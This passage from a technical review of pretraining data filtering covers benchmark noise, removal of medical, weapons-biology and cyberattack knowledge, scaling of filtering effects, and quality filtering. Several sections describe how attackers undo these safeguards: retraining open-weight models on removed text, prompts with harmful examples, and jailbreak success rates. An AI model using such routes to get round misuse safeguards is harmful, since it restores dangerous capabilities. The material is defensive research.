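| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |

Bits per byte is the loss on the correct answer, measured in bits and divided by the answer's length in bytes. Using it raised the ratio on most of the 30 benchmarks.

Noise alone can produce a low ratio. If 25 equally good models differed only by noise as large as that between checkpoints, the gap between the highest and lowest score would average about 3.9 standard deviations, a ratio of about 4. PIQA's ratio is barely higher. The weapons-biology models are larger and may give a clearer signal, but a filtering study with small models shouldn't rely on PIQA scores to show that a filter is harmless.

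Removing noisy parts of a benchmark can improve it. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 had a higher ratio than the full test. Using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping only six topics from AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Poor questions may explain some of the noise. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

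Researchers can also average the scores of the last few checkpoints, which requires no further training. This raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Most gains on single benchmarks were below one point, and a few scores fell slightly.

Filtering studies could use both methods, with some adjustments. For a removal filter, the signal is the difference between the baseline and the filtered model, and a benchmark that separates 25 corpora well may still be insensitive to missing virology data. Researchers should use other models to choose subjects, because choosing them by the difference their own filter caused would also select for lucky results. They should keep the subjects nearest to the forget domain in the retain test, even if these are noisy, since damage is most likely there. Averaging checkpoints reduces variation within a run but not between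 runs. O'Brien and colleagues released earlier checkpoints for most of their models, so other researchers could check whether the surprising gain on LAMBADA is larger than the usual variation.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering toxic text

The forget domains discussed so far have been bodies of facts. Developers also filter out insults, hate speech and other text that might teach a model to behave badly, but the evidence for this kind of filtering is less favourable.

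Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, in proportions from 0% to 25%, and trained each version with two random seeds. The more 4chan text a model had trained on, the more toxic its output was. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity during text generation, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none. The apparent value of filtering out such text therefore depends on whether researchers test the models with or without steering.

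Li and colleagues think that a model needs examples of toxic text to represent toxicity clearly, and that a clear representation is easier to suppress. To support this, they trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on the most 4chan text, a statistically significant difference. They also report that moderate amounts of toxic text improved MMLU scores. This is weaker evidence because models of this size trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens usually score close to chance on MMLU, and the versions with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

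In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with other changes to the data. They rewrote harmful pages as explanations of the harm, added examples of refusals and marked unsafe passages with a tag. With all these measures in place, attempts to get harmful output from their 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, so the drop can't be credited to filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that both research groups found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

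O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, the ways a model tends to behave. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, and a model that never encounters them can't easily reconstruct them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such facts, so a model can learn to do it from ordinary text. On this view, filtering can keep knowledge out of a model, but the model may need to learn what bad behaviour looks like in order to resist it.

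The evidence for this hypothesis is still thin. O'Brien and colleagues tested it with 250 harmful requests on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of such answers. These results fit the hypothesis, but they cover only behaviour in one pair of small models. The comparison with knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues' own experiment, which used larger models, different text and a different filter. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast.

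Rathi and Radford trained their medical models to refuse health questions but answer other requests. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the baseline, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Both filters had removed knowledge, so the distinction between knowledge and behaviour can't explain why only document filtering made the model harder to control.

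Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing is easy when a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also occur in harmless text, so a model trained without toxic examples can't rely on that difference. They also found that token-filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, as this explanation would predict. The explanation doesn't fully account for the poor result with document filtering. One possible reason for that result is that document filtering leaves medical words in pages on other subjects, which would make familiar and unfamiliar words harder to tell apart.

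Two other papers describe ways to improve models' behaviour without relying on deletion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved behaviour more than removing discussions of badly behaved ones, though it still recommends filtering out material on dangerous technical subjects. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting comments on safety into the training text at regular intervals. These results fit the idea that behaviour depends on what a model learns to do with harmful material, but they don't test whether the same is true of knowledge.

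Researchers could test this directly by filtering technical knowledge from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, removing the same number of tokens from each. They would then train models of the same size on both copies and on the unfiltered corpus, and give every model the same safety training. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering out technical knowledge should keep it out of the model even under attack, while filtering out toxic text should do little to prevent toxic output and might make it easier to provoke.

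## How the effect of removing a subject changes with model size

A larger baseline model is more capable in the forget domain, so filtering can remove more capability. But a larger filtered model may learn more from the relevant text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models at six sizes and concluded that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for the far larger models that companies release.

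### Six model sizes and four versions of the text

The experiment used four versions of the training text: the unfiltered educational web pages, the same pages without the medical documents, and two versions with token filtering (loss masking and removal). Every model trained at the compute-optimal ratio. With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N²:

| Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to the smallest model |
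|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1.2 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 113 | 2.3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 |
| 224 | 4.5 | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 13 |
| 521 | 10.4 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 73 |
| 1,030 | 20.6 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 285 |
| 1,816 | 36.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 886 |

Training settings that suit small models better than large ones can mislead a study of scale by making the large models look worse than they should. Rathi and Radford first used Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), but found it left the larger models undertrained. They switched to AdamW, a more common optimizer, and chose the learning rate with a method designed to carry settings over from small models to large ones.

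On medical papers, the filtered models' loss fell more slowly with added compute than the baseline's, so the gap between them widened.

### How a loss becomes a compute slowdown

It is hard to tell from a difference in loss alone how much a filter has achieved. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into compute, by asking how small a training budget would make an unfiltered model equally bad at predicting medical papers. The calculation has three steps:

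1. Plot the baseline models' medical loss against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie roughly on a straight line, which means that L = k × C^(−α), where k and α are constants.
2. Take a filtered model that used compute C_f and has medical loss L_f. Find the compute C_b at which the baseline's line reaches the same loss: C_b = (k/L_f)^(1/α).
3. Divide one by the other. The compute slowdown is S = C_f/C_b.

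The result depends only on how much higher the filtered model's loss is than that of a baseline with the same compute, L_b:

S = (L_f/L_b)^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.1, so that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 21%. A filtered model whose loss is 20% above the baseline's has a slowdown of about 6. At 40% above, the slowdown is 29, and at 2.4 times the baseline's loss it is more than 6,000. Measuring the filtered model's loss 5% too high would raise the slowdown by 63%, so a very large slowdown is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

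For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. By the formula 120N², the token-removal model predicts medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million.

The same algebra shows what "more effective with scale" means. If the filtered models follow their own line, L = k_f × C^(−β), the slowdown at compute C is

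S = (k_f/k)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Rathi and Radford found that β is smaller than α on medical text, so the slowdown grows with model size. If the two were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size. As long as β is above zero, the slowdown grows more slowly than compute does, and the filtered models keep getting better at predicting medical text.

For a developer worried about misuse, that absolute improvement may matter more than the comparison with the baseline. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, about 250,000 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest, the model would match an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations on the removed subject. At the compute-optimal ratio, that unfiltered model would have about 11 billion parameters. It would have used more than half as much compute as the baseline in the weapons-biology study,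 which had learned enough biology that filtering clearly lowered its score. If the slowdown kept growing, the matching model would be smaller, but nobody has measured the slowdown at that scale.

### Whether the baseline curve reaches far enough

The largest model in the study used only 886 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the matching baseline used about 5.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, one eighth of the smallest model's compute. The largest token-removal model must therefore have had a higher medical loss than any of the six baselines in the table. The smaller token-removal models presumably had even higher losses, so their slowdowns also depend on the part of the baseline's curve below 61 million parameters.

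Rathi and Radford write in their appendix that they interpolated the baseline's curve linearly on logarithmic axes. They don't mention extending the curve past its last point, so they either included a smaller baseline or continued the straight line downwards. The appendix lists training settings for a model with 13 million parameters, which at the same ratio would take about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. That is low enough to cover the comparison for the largest model. However, they describe their pretraining experiments as starting at 61 million parameters, and they mention a 13-million-parameter model only as a deliberately weak classifier.

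Extending the line below the smallest baseline would probably exaggerate the slowdown. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, part of the loss is an error that no model can remove, which makes the curve steeper for small models than for large ones. A steeper curve would reach the filtered model's loss at a larger baseline, so the slowdown would be below 7,000. It would still be above 886 if the filtered model really did worse on medical papers than the smallest baseline. "Roughly a thousand or more" is therefore a safer reading than 7,000. The figure of 30 for document filtering doesn't depend on extending the line, because 330 million parameters is well inside the range of models tested.

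### How much the missed text should matter

Document filtering leaves much medical text in place. Rathi and Radford's token classifier finds at least one medical token in about 77% of the training documents, and labels more than a tenth of the tokens as medical in 37%. The document filter deletes only 18% of documents, so at least 19% of all documents remain in the training text even though more than a tenth of their tokens are medical. They remain because the filter has to keep or delete each document whole. Poor classification is not the cause, since the document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on its own task, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier.

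A rough calculation gives an idea of how large a slowdown to expect. Suppose that a filter misses a share m of the medical text and that the missed text is as instructive as the rest. A compute-optimal baseline with m times as many parameters would train on m times as many tokens, and therefore on the same amount of medical text, using m² times the compute. The filtered model is larger, so it should learn at least as much from that text as the small baseline does. This puts a limit on the slowdown:

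S ≤ 1/m²

A document filter that missed 18% of the medical text would produce a slowdown of at most 31, close to the measured 30. To produce a slowdown of 7,000, a token filter could miss at most 1.2%. But the token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. If it missed even a tenth of the medical tokens, the slowdown would be at most 100.

The measured slowdown for token removal is therefore much larger than this simple picture can explain. Models may learn little from the missed tokens, because a classifier is most likely to miss ambiguous words, and a medical word is less informative when the filter has hidden the words around it. The reference labels also contain errors, so the classifier may miss fewer tokens than it seems to. Text loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because token-filtered models were never trained to predict medical words.

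The limit 1/m² is also the same at every model size, so it can't explain why the slowdown grows with size. The growth is good news for developers if it happens because stray words become relatively less useful to larger models. But if the loss measure exaggerates the slowdown more as models get larger, developers can learn little from the growth about what a larger model would know.

### What happens when the labels are worse

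Medical text is fairly easy to recognize, and a classifier for a dangerous subject may make more mistakes. To simulate this, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share r of their token classifier's labels before filtering, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. A label is then correct if the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. With an accuracy a of 0.89, the error rate is

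1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping one in ten of the classifier's labels raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. Models of up to 521 million parameters were trained at each level of noise. The slowdown from filtering fell sharply with the first added errors and then levelled off, so a small improvement to a good classifier helps more than the same improvement to a bad one.

Flipping labels at random only roughly simulates real classifier mistakes, which tend to cluster. For example, a classifier that missed toxicology would leave the language model competent in that field while barely changing its average loss on medical papers. If the subject being removed is dangerous, that remaining competence could matter more than the average loss.

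A developer with a poor classifier can lower the classifier's threshold so that it deletes nearly all of the target text, along with much harmless text. Rathi and Radford argue that this can still work with enough compute, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In their experiments on models with up to 521 million parameters, as model size increased, stricter filters brought the models closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. At any given size, though, the strictest filters made the models worse at everything.

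This argument relies on large models being able to learn a subject from little text. The same ability could help them learn medicine from the small amount of medical text that even a strict filter misses. Stricter filtering works for large models only if it makes the forbidden text much scarcer than the harmless text they need.

Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, using each to delete 20% of tokens, and found that the more accurate ones gave a better trade-off between loss on medical text and loss on other text. Their best classifier combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" depends on the words on both sides. It has 224 million parameters and an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

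Another experiment tested whether a classifier can become more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. A 13-million-parameter model labelled the data, and the 224-million-parameter model trained on those labels. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one at classifying tokens but less accurate at classifying documents. This would matter most to a developer with no stronger model to do the labelling. However, when classifiers were trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, the disadvantage of the resulting filters increased with model size, so tests on small models may understate it.

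### What the largest models could answer

All the evidence for a trend comes from text loss, since question tests gave useful results only at 1.8 billion parameters. The near-chance scores on medical exams at that size show that the filters removed usable knowledge. But they can't distinguish a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one, because even a 30-fold slowdown makes the filtered model only as capable as a 330-million-parameter baseline, which would be too weak to score much above chance on these exams.

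Free-form answers show the difference between document filtering and token filtering more clearly. When asked how adults get botulism, the baseline correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also named food, but listed the wrong bacteria and a fungal toxin. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes, and the token-removal model described cell division.

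Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was factually correct, yes or no, and could mark an answer correct even if it didn't address the question. The paper gives two figures for token filtering, 10 and 20 times less correct than the baseline. If all the baseline's answers had been correct, then 10% or 5% of the filtered models' answers would have been correct. Very few of them were correct in either case, but the ratio is too uncertain to compare with the compute slowdown.

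### Relearning the subject

Size also affects how easily someone can teach a filtered model the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models further on medical papers and measured how much of this training the models needed to match the baseline's loss. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that alters a trained model so its internal activity on the unwanted subject resembles noise.

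At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The advantage of filtering over RMU also increased with model size.

But larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute, regardless of the method used to protect them. By this measure, filtering became easier to undo as models grew, even though the compute slowdown increased. An attacker may still have needed more compute in absolute terms, because pretraining compute grew so much across the series.

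The comparison with RMU also shows that a high loss can be a misleading measure of how little a model knows. The RMU model started with a medical loss about three times as high as the token-removal model's, yet it recovered with far less training. It probably still had medical knowledge in a form it could not use. This is less of a concern with filtering, because the filtered model never trained on most of the medical text.

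### The dispute about frontier models

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend might reverse in much larger models. Such a model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that a search tool adds to its prompt. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They cite Wallace and colleagues, who found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but they think the outcome may depend on how developers filter the data.

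Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 post on X that the company had looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. He reported that deleting only closely related information had fairly small effects on what the models could do, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved this, but success would probably have required deleting so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter for that too, he wrote, but it did not provide enough assurance against misuse. The company preferred classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

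Wei's post and the positive results that Chen and colleagues published at the same company in August 2025 may describe similar effects, even though they seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered the score by 2.9 points, a third of the baseline's margin above chance. A researcher studying filters could reasonably call that drop promising, even if it seems small to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Wei gave no scores or model sizes, so his post doesn't show whether the filters worked less well in larger models or fell short of a stricter standard.

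Kyle O'Brien, lead author of the weapons-biology study, replied that Wei's account was useful but left out too much to settle the question. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, what text had replaced the deleted documents, and whether the company had tried to repair any damage to the model's knowledge of nearby subjects by adding safe data. He also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. According to O'Brien, EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering scales but did not have the compute.

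O'Brien also answered the objection about useful science by suggesting that a developer could train one model on filtered text for the general public, then train a copy of it on the deleted text for registered biologists. Rathi and Radford propose something similar, and note that adding the subject back would take a developer fairly few resources but would still take an attacker a lot. This would work for a company that controls access to its models, but not for the maker of an open-weight model, because anyone could copy the biologists' version once it was public.

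In a later post, O'Brien (2026) is more pessimistic about filtering. He argues that it is not enough on its own for open-weight models, because an attacker can train them on the missing text or put it in the prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models improve, and worries that his earlier paper was too optimistic. When he wrote that paper in 2025, he thought that a model with a search tool offered little to an attacker, who could use the tool directly. He changed his mind after finding that AI agents greatly sped up his own programming, even though he already knew how to program.

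A commenter on one of O'Brien's posts raises another possibility, that a capable enough model could work out dangerous knowledge from the ordinary science it is allowed to learn. In a post about GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic concedes that some capabilities with both harmful and peaceful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not yet tested GRAM at frontier scale, and has measured its effects only by how well models predict text.

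Testing these objections requires different experiments. If larger models learn more from the text a filter misses, the compute slowdown should stop growing and eventually fall, which researchers could detect with a longer series of models. If larger models look up the missing facts or reason their way to them, the slowdown could stay very high while the models became more dangerous. Testing for that requires giving both the filtered model and the baseline practical tasks and search tools.

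### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a comparison at a much larger scale. It describes its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 1,600 times the size of Rathi and Radford's biggest model. Moonshot tried to reduce the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks while keeping its general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the protective measures scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified these results.

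Moonshot filtered only some stages of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a later stage that uses more carefully selected text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Moonshot's comparison therefore measures the combined effect of removing text and removing practice tasks.

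Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering would have only a small effect if it started late. In their models of up to 521 million parameters, delaying the start by 40% of training made filtering about ten times less effective. By the rough limit given earlier, a filter that misses at least 40% of the relevant text can cause a slowdown of at most about 6. If Kimi learned about software vulnerabilities in its main pretraining, removing text about them from the later stages could not undo that.

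Cybersecurity is also harder than medicine to separate from the rest of the training data. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to attack the program or to fix it, and a model can learn a lot of that skill from ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking and cybersecurity, because the harmful and beneficial skills are so closely connected.

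The score fell from 90.5% to 81%, or by about a tenth, but the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. This test has the opposite problem from one with a weak baseline. Most of the tasks must be easy for a baseline that scores 90.5%, and a filter may do more damage to harder skills that the test doesn't cover. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of success, which fell from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. The same proportional change in the odds would take a model from 50% to 31%. With only 100 independent tasks, the difference between the two scores would be just short of statistical significance.

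O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak" and worries that headlines about curbed hacking abilities hide this. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), Moonshot accepts that the model can still find security flaws but claims it is worse at this than other advanced models already available. The company planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November, after which anyone could train it further on the missing material. Even with the filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on the cyber test, so the measures did not offset one generation of general progress.

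## How the benefit of quality filtering changes with model size and compute

Rathi and Radford's removal filters had a larger effect on larger models, but the benefit of quality filtering tends to shrink as models grow and train for longer. A strict quality filter raises the average value of a token but leaves fewer tokens. A small training run never uses them all, but a large run does, and the developer then has to repeat the good text or add worse text.

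Repeated text helps a model less than new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that each additional pass over the same data helps less than the one before, and that the total benefit has a ceiling.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose a loose filter keeps 100 billion tokens and a strict one keeps the best 10 billion, and that each strictly filtered token is worth three loosely filtered ones. Suppose also that k passes over a set of U tokens are worth as much as a single pass over

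U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/15))]

new tokens. This is close to k × U for the first few passes but never exceeds 16 × U. If the model size is fixed and the loss is 2 + 411/V^0.28, where V is the value of the training text in loosely filtered tokens, the results are:

| Training tokens | Passes over the strict set | Passes over the loose set | Loss with the strict filter | Loss with the loose filter |
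|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.65 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1 | 2.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 10 | 2.22 | 2.19 |
| 10 trillion | 1,000 | 100 | 2.22 | 2.16 |

The two loss curves cross at about 520 billion tokens. A developer who compared the filters at 100 billion tokens would choose the strict one, even though the other gives lower loss in a run of a trillion tokens.

### DataComp-LM

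A public contest did much to make strict filtering popular. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) released the 240-trillion-token crawl that Mohri and colleagues later used, and invited other researchers to filter it. Every contestant uses the same training recipe, with models ranging from 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. The organizers score the models on 53 tests.

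The organizers ran 416 experiments to find a good starting point. Their best filter, DCLM-Baseline, first applies the RefinedWeb rules and removes duplicates. A fastText classifier then scores the remaining documents by how closely they resemble instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, scored 41.0 on Core when the filter kept the top 10% of documents, 39.8 when it kept 15% and 38.7 when it kept 20%. Core is an average of 22 tests, on which guessing earns 0 and a perfect model earns 100.

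The final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the crawl. (Mohri and colleagues report 2.1%, but from a much smaller sample, which probably contained fewer duplicates to remove.) A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute.

The contest could not test what happens when good text runs out, because contestants at every model size start with about 57 times as many raw tokens as they need for training. A filter can discard 98% of the pool and still leave enough text for a single pass. A company that trains on tens of trillions of tokens does not have that much spare text.

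Li, Fang and colleagues checked whether results from small models predict those from larger ones. Across ten data selection methods, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at 412 million and 0.919 with scores at 1.4 billion. This is good evidence that small runs are enough to distinguish good methods from bad ones when fresh text is plentiful. Li, Fang and colleagues name the strict filtering ratio as a possible limitation, because only about a trillion of the 3.8 trillion tokens remain after removing all near-duplicates.

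### Looser filters for larger models

The best filter can become looser with scale even when no text is repeated. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking, which selects documents that resemble benchmark questions. The method converts about 14,000 questions from the benchmarks' training sets and 10 million web documents into vectors, so that similar texts lie close together. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. It then trains a fastText classifier to recognize documents in the top-scoring tenth, and uses the classifier to filter the rest of the collection.

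The researchers trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations and calculated how much compute it takes to reach a given accuracy when training on each dataset. On average, training on data selected by benchmark-targeted ranking took 2.1 times less compute than training on DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times less than training on unfiltered data. The advantage over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8-fold in one text collection and 2.5-fold in the other. Even the unfiltered data in both collections had already gone through basic cleaning. One collection was the text left after applying the RefinedWeb rules, about a tenth of the raw crawl.

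The 4.7-fold gain also applies only to the ten benchmarks the filter was designed to target. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks and tested on the same ten, the gain over unfiltered data was about 3-fold. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, models trained with this second version of the filter needed about twice as much compute as models trained on unfiltered data. A filter can therefore improve average performance while making a model worse at something the developer cares about.

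The study also shows how the advantage of filtering changes during a longer run. These are the scores of a 6.7-billion-parameter model on text from the RefinedWeb collection, in percent:

| Filter | Ten-test average, 140 billion tokens | Ten-test average, 1.4 trillion tokens | MMLU, 140 billion tokens | MMLU, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic cleaning | 56.0 | 63.3 | 27.4 | 54.6 |
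| DCLM-Baseline | 61.0 | 64.8 | 52.8 | 63.1 |
| Benchmark-targeted ranking | 62.3 | 66.5 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

With ten times as much training, benchmark-targeted ranking's lead on the ten-test average fell from 6.3 points to 3.2, and DCLM-Baseline's fell from 5 to 1.5. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since ten repeated runs at the shorter length had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. Filtering could still save as much compute, though, because each further point is harder to gain as scores rise.

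On MMLU, comparison with a weak baseline exaggerated the benefit of filtering. After 140 billion tokens, the unfiltered model was barely above chance, and the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 25 points higher. That gap mostly reflected which model rose above chance first. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the unfiltered model had learned to answer many of the questions, and the gap was 8.5 points.

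To find the best strictness, the researchers trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of tokens. The strictest filter was best below about 10²¹ operations, and the top 10% was best at around 10²². Beyond 10²³, where the fitted curves extend past the scaling runs, the best choice was the top 30%. They summarize the trend as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute. This gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³. The real optimum could easily differ by a factor of two, since they tried only four percentages.

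The formula is uncertain when extended to larger amounts of compute. It reaches 100%, meaning no filter beyond basic cleaning, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than the largest training runs already use. But that formula comes from Nemotron-CC, a collection with many machine-written paraphrases. On the RefinedWeb collection, the fit is 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14, which reaches 100% only at about 10³⁰ operations. The two formulas give nearly the same value at 10²⁰ operations, but their estimates of when to stop filtering beyond basic cleaning differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The researchers warn that another kind of curve might fit better near 100%.

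The best filter also loosened much more slowly when only the amount of training text grew. For a model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best percentage of data to keep was 0.26 × D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. That gives 7% for 140 billion tokens and 13% for 15 trillion. A company that trains a small model for a very long time should therefore filter more strictly than one that spends the same compute on a larger model.

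All of these fits assume an unlimited supply of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 24 passes over it. If repetition makes strict filters less effective, the best filter for a large run should be looser than the formulas predict.

### Ten passes over a strictly filtered set

Repeating training data does less damage than one might expect if the developer adjusts the training settings. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of the RefinedWeb collection that a classifier ranks highest, with the full collection. They used the same total number of training tokens for both, so a model could make ten passes over the smaller set or one over the larger.

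The setting that mattered was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to memorize the text. Fang and colleagues trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, with these Core scores:

| Passes over the data | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
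| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With normal weight decay, training for ten passes over the same text scored 6.1 points lower than a single pass over new text. Doubling the weight decay recovered 3.4 of those points. With that change, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over RefinedWeb at several compute budgets. Using the same settings for both datasets would have understated how well the strict filter can perform.

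Training on more tokens per parameter also made repetition less harmful relative to the RefinedWeb model. A larger model trained on the same number of tokens tolerated fewer passes over the data. Higher-quality text was no more repeatable. Repeating C4, RefinedWeb or DCLM-Baseline gave similar diminishing returns in loss, so DCLM-Baseline did well because it was better to begin with.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of each document according to its quality score. When a 7-billion-parameter model had far more text available than it needed, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked best. When distinct text was scarcer, using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones scored 41.2 on Core, compared with 40.4 for two methods that used only the top documents. This difference is small, and they don't report how much scores would vary across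 repeated runs.

They also warn that the main result probably reverses when data is much scarcer than compute, where a few passes over RefinedWeb should beat a great many over DCLM-Baseline. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) similarly found that, when the starting selection was only the top 1% of documents, accepting slightly worse text to get a larger set consistently beat repeating the smaller one.

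### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which text is scarce and compute is nearly free. They asked how low a loss each dataset could reach if researchers could choose any model size and any number of passes:

L*(D) = the minimum, over model size M and training steps N, of the loss after training on dataset D

They could not afford to train on a whole web crawl, so they scaled the problem down. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

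| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| Everyday English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Removal of repetitive documents | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and increased the number of passes over the data until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. Some runs processed 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the unfiltered sample. They tuned the weight decay for each run, partly because of Fang and colleagues' results.

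The unfiltered text gave the highest loss of all six datasets at small compute budgets and the lowest at the largest budgets. In models with at least 330 million parameters, it gave a lower loss than all five filtered datasets after enough training, and larger models reached this point earlier. With the 15-million-parameter model, there was no sign that the unfiltered text would ever match the datasets made with the four looser filters.

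This result is more surprising because one would expect the test text to favour the filtered models. The researchers averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a set of synthetic educational texts), which are all closer to the text that quality filters are meant to keep than to the raw crawl. Scores on three easy question benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

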